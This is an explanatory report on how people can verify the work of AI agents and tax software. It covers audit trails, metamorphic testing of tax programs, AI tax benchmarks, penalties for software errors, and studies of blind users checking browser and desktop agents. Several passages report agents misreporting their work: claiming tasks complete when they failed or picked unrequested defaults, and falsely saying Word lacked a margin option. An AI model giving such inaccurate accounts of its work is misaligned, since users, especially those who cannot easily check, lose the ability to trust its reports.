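PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six large banks want every purchase by an agent to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for. Such a record would also serve the banks' own interests by helping them show that a customer had authorized a disputed payment. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has warned that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace.

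### Where the comparison with older software breaks

Some of what happened at Hello Digit could already happen with an AI agent, because it didn't depend on how the software worked internally. The company promised more than its software could do, the failures affected a small share of customers, and the company knew the failure rate while customers didn't. The inattention that Einav and colleagues measured doesn't depend on the software's internals either, and it would probably get worse if agents took over more of a household's small recurring payments.

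But older financial software performed a narrow task. Hello Digit's app moved money from checking to savings, so a worried customer knew which transfers to check. An agent with a payment card and a browser can sign a contract, change an address or cancel an insurance policy, and a customer who checks only the bank balance will miss these actions.

Older software also failed more consistently. The SEC could determine that Wealthfront's program had no instruction to monitor for wash sales, which was true for every account. An agent may handle the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next, so one customer's complaint is weaker evidence about everyone else's results, and the provider can't settle the question by reading a line of code. Still, thousands of users share the same underlying model and therefore some of its tendencies. A provider or regulator could run the same request many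 times and measure how often it goes wrong.

Registration also helped. Wealthfront had been registered with the SEC since 2008 and had to keep certain records, so the SEC knew whom to examine and had records to request. A general-purpose agent that pays a bill through its user's browser usually comes from a company that is neither a bank nor an investment adviser.

The most important difference for users is that whether an AI agent made an error may depend on what the user asked for. An overdraft is bad for nearly any customer, and a wash sale can be identified without knowing the client's intentions. The SEC could calculate from years of trades that at least 31% of accounts were affected, without asking any client what they had wanted. Suppose two people's agents each sell $5,000 of shares on the same morning. One user had asked for the sale to pay for a roof, while the other had asked only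 what the shares were worth. The brokerage's records of the two sales would look the same, so an examiner with only those records could not find the mistake. The second user could find it in a minute if they looked.

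## Can a taxpayer tell whether tax software got the return right?

The user whose shares an agent sold by mistake could spot the error because they knew what they had asked for. That knowledge is little help with a tax return, because the law and the year's facts determine the figures. The finished return shows every figure before anyone signs, but most people can't tell whether a credit of $2,480 is correct, including many who prepare their taxes without a professional. More than 72 million people in the US did so in 2020, according to *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022).

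### Why there is no answer key

Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. A calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that adds numbers. A tax return has no oracle because the right result depends on the taxpayer's circumstances, and working it out takes accounting and legal knowledge.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, doesn't have the answers either. According to *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), it has no tax engine of its own, meaning software that turns a taxpayer's facts into a completed return. Companies have to build their own from more than 75,000 pages of federal and state rules, and only about a dozen have ever existed. In 2007, a Treasury inspector general recommended that the IRS test the programs in its free filing scheme. The IRS objected that this would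 be a "monumental challenge" (Lincoln Daily News, 2007).

The IRS's electronic filing system often detects common errors and sends the return back, according to the agency's guidance, *Common tax return mistakes to avoid*. But it can also accept a return that is wrong or reject one that is right. In 2019, the IRS incorrectly rejected 28,411 electronic returns because of programming errors, according to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Reports Results of 2019 Filing Season*. In April 2026, Michigan's tax system sent about 27,000 letters that wrongly told people that they owed tax they had already paid or that they had to repay their refunds, according to Bramwell (2026), *Michigan Treasury Officials Grilled About Tax Error Affecting 27,000 Filers*.

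Some figures are hard to reproduce even for someone who knows the rules. Thomson Reuters' *Calculations in worksheets for Publication 974, Premium Tax Credit* describes a circular calculation for self-employed people who buy health insurance. Their insurance deduction lowers their income, their income affects their health insurance credit, and the credit affects the deduction. Anyone checking by hand has to repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

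### Changing one fact

Metamorphic testing gets around the oracle problem, the lack of a known correct answer to check against, by comparing a program's answers to related inputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees can still check that the program gives the same value for 400 degrees, because adding 360 degrees to an angle doesn't change its sine. If the two values differ, the program has a fault.

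The same can work for tax. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, use the example of two taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. Blind people get a larger standard deduction, so if T is the tax that the software calculates,

**T(blind taxpayer) ≤ T(identical sighted taxpayer)**

A program that breaks this rule is wrong, even if nobody knows what either person should pay.

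Oregon, for example, gives a tax credit to low-income families with young children. According to the Oregon Department of Revenue's *Oregon Kids Credit return adjustments*, the credit for tax year 2025 is $1,050 for each child under six, up to five children, if the family's modified income is $26,550 or less. It shrinks above that income and reaches zero at $31,550. Federal law now lets people deduct some overtime pay, but Oregon adds the deducted amount back when it calculates income for this credit.

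Suppose two parents each have one three-year-old and $29,050 of income before any overtime deduction. The only difference is that $2,500 of the second parent's pay is deductible overtime. Since $29,050 is halfway between the two limits, each parent should get half the credit if it shrinks evenly.

| | First parent | Second parent |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible overtime | $0 | $2,500 |
| Income for the credit, calculated correctly | $29,050 | $29,050 |
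| Correct credit | $525 | $525 |
| Income for the credit in faulty software | $29,050 | $26,550 |
| Credit in faulty software | $525 | $1,050 |

The second parent could run this test at home by removing the overtime deduction and checking whether the credit changes. The refund may change for other reasons, but the credit should stay at $1,050. If it drops to $525, something is wrong.

To see that, the parent has to know that overtime shouldn't affect the credit. But in January 2026 the department's form instructions were wrong, and it had also given software companies incorrect information, so tax programs made the mistake in the table. A parent who carefully followed the instructions would have expected the higher credit.

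Comparing two taxpayers' results can also miss an error that affects both. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues imagine a program that charges a flat 12% on all income, when the correct rates for a single person are 10% up to $11,600 and 12% on the next band. On $20,000 of taxable income, the correct tax is $2,168, but the program charges $2,400. It still passes the test that people with more income must pay at least as much tax.

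One way to catch a faulty tax program is to compare how fast the tax rises at different incomes. An extra $1,000 should add $100 of tax for someone earning $10,000 and $120 for someone earning $20,000, but the faulty program adds $120 both times. Few taxpayers would think of this test, but a software company could run it thousands of times overnight.

### Who finds the faults?

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used metamorphic testing on OpenTaxSolver, a free, open-source tax program. They examined the earned income tax credit, which lowers taxes for low- and moderate-income workers. For 2020, a married couple filing together could not get the credit with income above $56,844, and married people filing separately could not get it at all. The program's 2020 version failed every test of the income limit and most tests of the rule on separate filing. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed both sets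 of tests. The separate-filing fault disappeared from the 2021 version without a repair, because the law had changed and now allowed what the program was doing.

The researchers published this in May 2022, about a year after people would have filed with the 2020 version. They tested invented taxpayers, so they don't know how many real returns were wrong. If the program wrongly let a user claim the credit, the user would have seen only a bigger refund.

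Faults can also deny people money. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues report that the program TaxSlayer blocked eligible people from claiming health insurance credits. They cite a 2017 list of the program's bugs and workarounds on the site TaxPrep4Free.org, but don't say how many people were affected. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the National Taxpayer Advocate tested free programs for tax year 2005 on four fictitious taxpayers. Several programs never prompted users about special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. Users would have noticed the omission only if they already knew about the relief, because nothing on the return would have looked wrong.

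These sources give more detail on who noticed four other faults: the ABA Journal's *TurboTax Revises Software After Retired Lawyer Spots a Glitch*, MPR News' *Minn. finds more TurboTax problems* (2013), Rogoway's *TurboTax Promises Refunds to Oregon Filers Whose Returns It Bungled* (2024) and the Oregon Department of Revenue's *Direct File Oregon updated to calculate Oregon Kids Credit correctly*.

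| Fault | People or returns affected | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboTax counted some federal retirees' medical premiums twice | Perhaps "several thousand" returns | A retired lawyer | While doing his own taxes |
| TurboTax made several errors on Minnesota returns | About 10,000 customers | The state | By March 2013, during filing season |
| TurboTax gave some Oregonians the wrong deduction | More than 12,000 filers | The state, and at least one customer | Early April 2024, just before the deadline |
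| Tax programs miscalculated the Oregon Kids Credit | Fewer than 500 returns by January 30, 2026 | The state | In the first week of processing |

State tax departments found three of the four, probably because they can compare thousands of returns. In the Kids Credit case, Oregon had processed about 135,000 returns by the end of that first week. The state's own filing program had the same fault, so a family that used it to check a commercial program would have got the same wrong answer.

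The 2024 Oregon fault is the best example of what an ordinary user can do. TurboTax had recommended the standard state deduction to people who would have saved money by itemizing (listing their actual deductible expenses). The Bend Bulletin's *TurboTax error shrinks refunds for some Oregon income tax filers* (2024) reports that one customer, Chuck Bradford, compared his return with the previous year's and saw fewer deductions. He went back through it and found a checked box asking for the standard deduction even if itemizing was better. He said he had never checked it. His comparison was in effect a metamorphic test in which the second taxpayer was himself a year earlier. This method works best for people whose lives haven't changed much since their last return.

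Most of the 12,000 taxpayers probably didn't catch the error. In a letter to Intuit, the company that makes TurboTax, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) argued that many would never learn on their own that they had overpaid, because people dread filing and avoid thinking about taxes afterwards. Even when the state alerted Intuit in early April, the company said it couldn't reproduce the problem and, by Rogoway's account, acknowledged it only after the deadline had passed.

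### How accurate is AI on individual returns?

In July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on TaxCalcBench, getting 32% of returns fully right. The 51 returns were fairly simple, and the models received all the information they needed. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which makes a conventional tax engine, and they set the score for conventional software at 100%. The faults in Oregon and Minnesota show that this is too high.

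*TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests AI agents on preparing tax year 2025 returns for 55 invented taxpayers. Each agent gets some of the facts, a collection of IRS guidance, an empty return and 30 minutes. It can learn the remaining facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right questions. To produce the answer key, the researchers wrote 3,142 rules linked to official sources. An accountant validated every rule and reviewed all 55 completed returns.

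| What had to be right | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The final outcome on the main tax form | 81.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Each of the important fields, averaged | 91.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Every important field on the return | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

A tax return can have the right final outcome and still contain a mistake. Fable 5.1 got the outcome right in 81.8% of cases, but no model got every important field right in more than 64.0%. So in at least 17.8% of cases, Fable 5.1 got the right outcome with at least one important field wrong. Even a user who knew the correct refund would have approved all of these returns if they had checked only that.

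A mistake that doesn't change this year's tax can still be expensive if the figure carries over to a later return. In *Beacom v. Commissioner*, a couple relied on TurboTax to track a tax credit and carry it forward over several years. The IRS disallowed the credit and determined that they owed $11,057 in tax and a $2,211.40 penalty, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation*.

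The stronger models' remaining errors cluster in a few places. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs, for example, was 5.2 times its average. A tax product could show a warning beside such lines, so that users could spend their time checking those instead of rereading their name and address.

Scores on corporate tax questions are weak evidence of whether an AI can get a family's return right. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) consists of research questions of the kind a large company's tax department handles. In September, Fable 5.1 led with 77.64%, a score that includes partial credit, and met every requirement on 49.22% of the questions.

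### Three people check their returns

Someone with one job and no tax credits can check nearly all of the return without relying on the software. They can compare the wage on the return with their W-2, the form on which an employer reports the year's pay, then subtract the standard deduction and look up the tax in the IRS table. In the 2024 table, a single person with $26,000 of taxable income owes $2,891. The check should take no more than fifteen minutes, or $5 worth of time at $20 an hour.

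The IRS requires people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to use the tax table. A user who multiplies income by the tax rates instead will get $2,888 and might wrongly think the software is off by $3. The W-2 itself can also be wrong. FinanceBuzz's *IRS Admits to Tax Form Error* (2026) reports that a federal payroll center miscalculated overtime on some employees' forms. A return that matched one of those forms would still contain the error, and only the employee's pay stubs might reveal it.

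A parent claiming family credits can check the facts that go into the return, such as a child's date of birth, better than any accountant. They can also compare the result with last year's, or change one fact at a time and see how the result changes. But a credit may change for a good reason, such as a pay rise or a child's sixth birthday, and the parent has to know the rules to tell whether the change is correct.

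The rule for when checking is worthwhile gives a rough estimate of how much time a parent should spend on it. If a $1,050 credit has a 5% chance of containing an error and the parent has a one-in-six chance of finding it, the check is worth $8.75, or about 26 minutes at $20 an hour. Those probabilities are only illustrative. Oregon's revenue director said even $100 can make a big difference for a low-income family. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes recommends the free help at volunteer tax sites across the US, but a parent with two jobs may not have time to visit one.

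The third filer can pay an accountant, who knows what to look for. For comparison, the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing, according to an IRS figure cited in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026). An accountant might notice a tax relief that the software didn't show. But the client usually can't judge the quality of the accountant's work, even after receiving it. A service like this is called a credence good.

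Feeling confident was a poor guide in the coding experiments, so none of the three should rely on it much. A taxpayer who files a wrong return may still get a refund on time and hear nothing more about it.

### Who owes the tax, the interest and the penalty?

Taxpayers owe the correct tax even if their software miscalculates it. Suppose someone should pay $10,000, but a software fault makes the return show $4,000, and the IRS finds the error a year later. They would owe the missing $6,000, plus about $420 in interest at 7% and a 20% penalty of $1,200. The IRS has charged 7% interest on underpaid estimated tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer*.

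The penalty is the only one of the three that depends on how the taxpayer behaved. It applies to negligence and to a "substantial" understatement, which the U.S. Tax Court's *Hopson v. Comm'r* defines as more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. A taxpayer can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), the same court said the most important factor is generally the taxpayer's effort to work out the right amount. The taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education also count, so a court may expect less from a beginner than from an accountant.

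Blaming the software has rarely worked. In *Morales*, a couple blamed TurboTax for their improper claim to the first-time homebuyer credit. The court answered that tax software is only as good as the information the taxpayer enters, and that even accidental misuse is no defense. It had said much the same in a 2010 case (TaxProf Blog, *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”*, 2010), and it did so again in 2017, when a taxpayer named Bulakites blamed TurboTax for his mistakes (Smalley, *Taxpayer cannot blame software*).

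Some of these taxpayers could have caught the error by looking at their return. One couple, the Busches, had their mortgage interest of $21,201.25 entered as $2,120,125. They blamed a feature of the program, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense*. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* points out that a quick glance would probably have revealed the error. In *Hopson*, the husband printed the return, but neither spouse reviewed it.

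These decisions are less relevant to a user who enters everything correctly, reads the whole return and still misses a fault in the program. Such a user has a better case against a penalty. In 2011, the Tax Court excused a man named Olsen from the penalty even though he had made the data-entry error himself, because it was an isolated slip and the court found him credible. Wood LLP's *No More Laughing* argues that his claim would have been even stronger if the software had made the mistake. More recently, according to the lawyer Christine Concepcion, a federal court let a taxpayer named Huang argue that she had relied on TurboTax in good faith, much as she might have relied on a professional, though the ruling only allowed her case to continue.

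Relying on a professional is safer than relying on tax software. Wood LLP's *IRS Waives* describes it as a classic way to show reasonable cause, even if the adviser turns out to be wrong. A filer who can afford an accountant therefore gets some protection from penalties as well as a second look at the return. That protection isn't automatic, though. *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes a 2025 case, *Ataya v. Commissioner*, in which the court upheld penalties against taxpayers who had used a preparer.

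An AI agent fits neither category neatly. When the court remarked on the information a taxpayer enters, it assumed that the taxpayer was the one entering it. An agent might read the W-2, type in the figures and choose the credits, leaving the user with much less to do and perhaps less idea of what to check. If an agent had misplaced the decimal point in the Busches' mortgage interest, a court could still ask why nobody had looked at the return. It would be harder to say what a reasonable user should have done about one wrong answer among the dozens the agent had entered for them.

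### What accuracy guarantees cover

Software companies offer to pay some of these costs. Intuit's policy is to pay the interest and penalties when its software's errors cause an underpayment, according to the ABA Journal. In the $10,000 example, that would cover up to $1,620, and the taxpayer would still owe the $6,000. They should have paid that money anyway, but paying it a year later can be difficult if they have already spent it.

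The customer usually has to notice an error and file a claim. In *Turbo errors on 2024 tax form*, a thread on Intuit's support forum, an Intuit employee tells an unhappy customer to always review a return before sending it, and to file a claim if the program calculated anything incorrectly. It is reasonable to expect a customer to catch a misplaced decimal point, but when a credit depends on a circular calculation, the customer may need an accountant just to find out that the guarantee applies.

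Intuit also promises the largest possible tax refund. Under the terms quoted in Wyden's letter, Intuit will refund the price of TurboTax if another method of preparing the return produces a larger refund or a smaller tax bill. It doesn't promise to pay the difference, and a customer has to prepare the return a second way to find out whether there is one.

The tax authority will often contact people who underpay, but those who overpay may not hear from anyone. Oregon corrected the Kids Credit returns automatically, and families only had to accept a smaller refund. The customers who overpaid because of TurboTax in 2024 had to amend their returns themselves, following instructions with 28 steps for the online version and 23 for the desktop version. They could then wait up to six months for the money, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2024). Nearly all of them had used the desktop version,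 for which Intuit offered $60 back, but only after they amended their returns. A customer who had overpaid by $600 would still have to recover that amount from the state.

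## How do disabled users check what an agent did?

Unlike a taxpayer who can read a tax credit but can't judge it, Ruth, the blind phone customer, understood introductory prices but couldn't read the price schedule in her contract. Her screen reader announced it only as a graphic. Most research on such accessibility barriers concerns blind people. Agents can save them a lot of time, but much of the evidence a sighted user would check is slow or impossible to use without sight.

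### How a screen reader presents a page

A sighted person who opens a shopping cart sees the items, the total and any warning almost at once. A screen reader user gets the same page one element at a time, in order. They can jump between headings or links with the keyboard, but only if the website's code marks them as headings or links. If a button has no label, the user may hear only "button". Patapati (2026), in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough*, adds that a page can change in one place while the user's attention is on another, and that browsers and screen readers don't announce such changes reliably.

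Even experienced blind and low-vision computer users are much slower than sighted users. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 computer tasks, such as adding a frying pan to a Walmart cart. The sighted group took an average of 92 seconds per task and succeeded 99% of the time. The blind and low-vision group took 211 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time, although they had used screen readers for an average of 14 years.

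Participants in that study weren't checking an agent's work, but if checking slows down by the same ratio, the ten-minute check of a $400 hotel booking would take a blind user about 23 minutes and cost $7.62 instead of $3.33. With a 5% error rate, a blind user would have to catch about 38% of errors for the check to be worthwhile, compared with about 17% for a sighted user.

Agents' records make checking harder for people who use screen readers, because many traces rely on screenshots, which a screen reader treats as pictures without text. A live view has the same problem. OpenAI's Operator streamed images from a remote browser, so users couldn't explore the page with their own screen reader. Blind and low-vision people who tried Operator in the *Morae* study (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it easy to instruct but struggled to verify the results on their own.

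A screen reader can read a written trace aloud, but listening to it takes a long time. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people about using AI tools for help with their computers. One said of long answers, "I can't just skim, so I listen, rewind, listen again." To check an instruction, participants had to try it, wait for the screen reader to read back the result, and sometimes undo it to be sure. A check that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, even people who could skim missed small errors.

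Tables and charts are harder still. *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 blind people checked AI-generated work in spreadsheets, where a screen reader user has to move through the grid cell by cell. Patapati cites an earlier study in which screen reader users took about three times as long as other people to get information from online charts and were 61% less accurate.

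A provider can give a blind user every record without giving them a practical way to check those records. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and points to the records behind each answer. According to the paper, opening such a record or going back to the original PDF may not be a practical check for a blind reader.

### A week with a browser agent

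For the Morae project, Peng and colleagues first gave four blind or low-vision people an open-source browser agent to use for a week. None of them had used an agent before. They made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out, on 40 platforms including shops, calendars and travel sites. The agent reported completing 484 of them. The researchers compared those reports with the agent's screenshots and logs.

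| What had happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 |
| The agent plainly failed | 113 |
| The request left out something important, and the agent didn't ask | 107 |
| Several options fit the request, and the agent picked one | 75 |

In one clear failure, the agent put "the cheapest" item in the cart without sorting the products by price. The 182 requests in the last two rows are harder to judge because the agent had to act on preferences that the user hadn't stated. The agent's completion reports were right 39% of the time if all of these requests count as errors, and 77% of the time if none do.

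It seems fairer to treat the two rows differently. If someone requests a flight without giving a date, the agent should ask for the date, so leaving the default in place and reporting success is an error. But if someone asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and three flavors cost the same, any of them satisfies the request. Counting only those 75 choices as correct gives 55%.

The user may still have wanted to choose the flavor. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants hadn't known there were other valid options. One said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." Like the £58 phone offer, these options were omitted.

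The 95% is less precise than it looks, because the interviews were designed around three ambiguous tasks per person, or twelve in total. They also included no sighted group for comparison, and sighted people miss alternatives too. One person who supervised Operator on manipulative websites hadn't noticed the other products, but could go back and scan the page in a few seconds, while a screen reader user would have to listen to the list.

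The agent still helped considerably. On the tasks chosen for the interviews, participants took 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with only a screen reader. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it. If users have a way to check the result, someone who saves almost three minutes on a task can spend two minutes checking and still finish sooner.

### An agent that stops to ask

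Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches a choice the user hasn't made. For the sparkling water, it works roughly like this:

1. Before each step, Morae examines a screenshot and the page's underlying structure.
2. It first takes the actions needed to make the choice clear, such as sorting the drinks by price.
3. It generates questions about whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves something out, then answers them.
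4. If there is a real choice and it has enough detail to describe the options, it pauses. If it lacks detail, it looks for more. If there is no choice to make, it continues.
5. During a pause, it plays a tone and presents the options as a short form with headings and labels that a screen reader can use.

The researchers compared Morae with Operator on 256 of the field-study requests, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded on a request if it paused at exactly the right step or, when no pause was needed, finished the task without pausing.

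| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae was better at detecting choices but worse at continuing a task without interruption. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made. Each unnecessary pause takes a screen reader user more time than it takes someone who can glance at the question and dismiss it.

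Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried both agents, and all preferred Morae. Tasks took longer with Morae (129 seconds, compared with 87 with Operator), but people completed more of them (5.5 on average, compared with 3.9) and made more choices that matched their preferences. They rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator. With Operator, one participant had "often felt uncertain" about whether a change had taken effect.

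Those ratings don't show that people would catch more errors with Morae. The researchers didn't plant any errors to test this, and the redesigned Microsoft display made sighted users more confident about errors they had missed. There is stronger evidence that Morae helps people make their own choices.

### What an accessible confirmation needs

Peng and colleagues suggest ending a task with a short question, such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?", and a link to the change. For a contract, the question has to come before the agent commits the user to anything. Ruth's agent could tell her: "£54 a month for six months, then £80. Total over two years, £1,764, plus £90 to leave your old contract. Two of your three numbers will move." Her screen reader could read this aloud in under half a minute, and she would know at once that something was wrong.

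But the agent writes that message, and an agent that had dismissed the page about the exit fee would probably leave out the £90. So the confirmation should link to the seller's own terms, as text that Ruth can open in her browser. It should also wait for her answer, since a message that disappears after ten seconds may be gone before her screen reader gets to it. Sounds such as Morae's tones are useful additions, but someone who is deaf and blind needs the same information on a braille display.

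Agents can't yet be relied on to stop at the right moment. Patapati's test, NeXUI, contains 225 tasks in which an agent has to explain each step in language suited to people who can't see the screen. In 43 of them, it also has to stop for approval, for example after filling in a payment but before pressing the final button. Patapati tried three of Google's smaller models on 25 tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded on 44%. The models received no screenshots, which may have held them back. No blind people took part, so the results don't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone.

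### Three weeks of desktop tasks

The Morae field study involved only four people and an old model. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, in which eight blind people used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The researchers built an interface called OLLA that gave audio feedback after each action and let participants use a screen reader to review what the agent had done. Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

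OpenAI's GPT-5, the model behind the agent, fully completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34%, and failed on 13%.

A partly completed task may be the hardest to check because the agent has changed something, often correctly. When asked to set the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. When asked for a centered page number in the footer, it inserted the number but didn't center it. A sighted user would see this immediately, but a blind user who hears that the number is there has to check its alignment separately with the screen reader, and may not think to. When saving a document as a PDF, the agent sometimes chose all the right options but didn't click the final Save button.

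In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. Someone who hadn't explored the margins menu would have had little reason to doubt the report. The researchers judged success from the logs, so the 52.5% figure doesn't show how many failures participants noticed themselves.

In interviews, some participants also said they had avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. Some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures, so trouble with advanced formatting in Word put them off similar tasks in OneNote. The success rate therefore covers only the tasks people were willing to give the agent, and probably leaves out many where an error would do the most harm. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," a condition that would suit many sighted users too.

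Much stronger models are now available and would probably complete more of these commands. In the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of the 60 tasks when it used screenshots and a mouse, as it normally does. It completed only 42% when restricted to a keyboard, as most screen reader users are, and 28% with the screen magnified to 150%, as someone with low vision might have it. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer current either, and the gap may have narrowed.

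The gap matters because a screen reader user could more easily follow an agent that navigated a page by keyboard, and take over when something went wrong. At the time of that test, agents worked best in a way that these users couldn't follow. A better model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be just as hard to find without sight.

### How blind people check other AI tools

Blind people had been checking AI's work for years before agents arrived, because they used phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI to describe photos and read printed text. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, about how they knew when these apps were wrong. The interviewees described four main methods, and their accounts suggest that these require roughly the following from the user.

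| Method | Time | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the app on things they already know | Many small trials | Good, if the trials are harmless | Complete |
| Using touch, hearing or another sense | Seconds | Complete | Complete, for familiar objects |
| Asking a sighted person | Depends on who is free | The helper may see private information | Lowest |
| Comparing apps, devices or other sources | Minutes, sometimes without a clear answer | Another company may receive the document | High |

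Users can test a tool on cases where they already know the answer to see how reliable it tends to be. One participant used Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. An agent's user could similarly ask it to fill a cart with last month's groceries, then compare the cart with the old order. This would show what mistakes the agent tends to make, but not whether a new order is right.

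**Other senses** work well in a kitchen. One participant could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking them, and another rejected an app's guess of "ice pop" because they could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Users can feel a parcel once it arrives, but they can't feel most of what an agent changes. Hearing is more useful. After Be My AI read out an office phone's extension, one participant called it and reached the school counselor instead. Ruth could also call her daughter's number, but it would still ring until the old account closed on day ten.

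**Asking a sighted person** was a common choice when mistakes would be serious. It also works for checking what an agent did, since a friend could read Ruth's price table to her in a minute. However, the friend would see her contract and would have to be available before the deadline. One participant lessened this problem by asking their father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that they could read the amount due without capturing the account number. Some people would also rather not ask. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* cites a study in which more than 60% of blind and low-vision participants preferred online accessibility forums to help from sighted colleagues, often because they didn't want to seem less capable. But forums aren't suitable for private documents such as bank statements.

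**Comparing tools** can leave the user still unsure. When one participant photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and another a hat. But an agent's user can compare its report with the shop's email or the entry on a bank statement, which the agent didn't write. These records are usually short and already in text, so comparing them with the report is probably the best way to check an agent's work. A second AI could also describe the agent's screenshots, but it can make mistakes too.

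None of these methods helps much if nothing seems wrong. Users automatically correct obvious misreadings, such as a web address ending in "dot corn". But when Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st instead of January 10th, the result sounded reasonable. An agent that booked an appointment from that reading would choose the wrong date without any sign of an error.

Knowing the subject helps blind users check an AI's output, as it seemed to help programmers. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026) found AI descriptions easiest to verify when they already knew something about the content. One participant used such knowledge to catch a wrong measurement that the tool hadn't flagged. People without that knowledge may have to rely on whether an answer sounds believable, which is a weak test of an agent's reports. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*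 (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, lists believability among the factors in deciding whether to check.

Asking the agent questions only partly solves this. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind or low-vision people questioned a person acting as an AI assistant about the shape of 3D models. They got a good general idea of each model but often couldn't specify a change to it, because they hadn't known which features to ask about. Similarly, Ruth could question her agent for an hour without thinking to ask what happens to the price after six months.

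### Deafness, cognitive disability, age and language

There seems to be much less research on other groups, and it mostly concerns whether people can use or trust AI rather than whether they can catch its mistakes.

Deaf people can usually read an agent's trace and inspect its screenshots, but they face other obstacles, such as an agent that gives confirmations only by voice, or a company that corrects mistakes only by phone, which would rule out Ruth's option of calling the provider. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice-based ways of using an assistant with a touch interface, so it addresses access rather than checking. The closest evidence on checking is an earlier study that Alharbi and colleagues describe, in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound-recognition app had raised a false alarm.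 They gave up some independence to check something they couldn't perceive, much as blind people do when they ask a sighted friend.

For people with cognitive disabilities, the main source is *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which reports on seven focus groups that included neurodivergent people and people with intellectual or developmental disabilities. The groups had only 20 members in total, across a wide range of disabilities, and they discussed trust in generative AI, not agents. Peng and colleagues suggest that simpler text could make Morae easier for people with cognitive disabilities to use, but a simpler message may leave out the detail that reveals an error. For example, a user who has forgotten the exact request can't tell from "Your shirt is on its way" that the agent made a mistake. "You asked me to find a shirt and not buy it. I bought one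 for $27" is almost as simple and shows the mistake.

Older adults are missing from much of this research. The diary study had only one participant over 65, and *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026) covers trust rather than the ability to find errors. Age itself may not be the main difficulty. A 75-year-old who has used a screen reader for decades may check an agent's work better than a 60-year-old who lost their sight last year and is learning to use both a screen reader and an agent.

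An agent can help people use websites in languages they don't speak. One participant in the Morae study gave commands in Polish on a Chinese website, and the agent carried them out and replied in Polish. The participant spoke no Chinese, so they couldn't compare the reply with the page. Someone in that position can still check prices, dates, quantities and the amount that leaves their bank account, but not the cancellation terms.

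Blind people who read languages other than English may have fewer tools to check with. Participants told Alharbi and colleagues that apps failed on Korean and Arabic text and offered little support for Khmer. The researchers cite an estimate that commercial text recognition is less than 75% accurate for printed Arabic, compared with 99% for printed English. Those figures predate the current generation of models, and accuracy may have improved a lot since. The diary study was entirely in English, so it offers no evidence on how often second-language users would notice a mistake.

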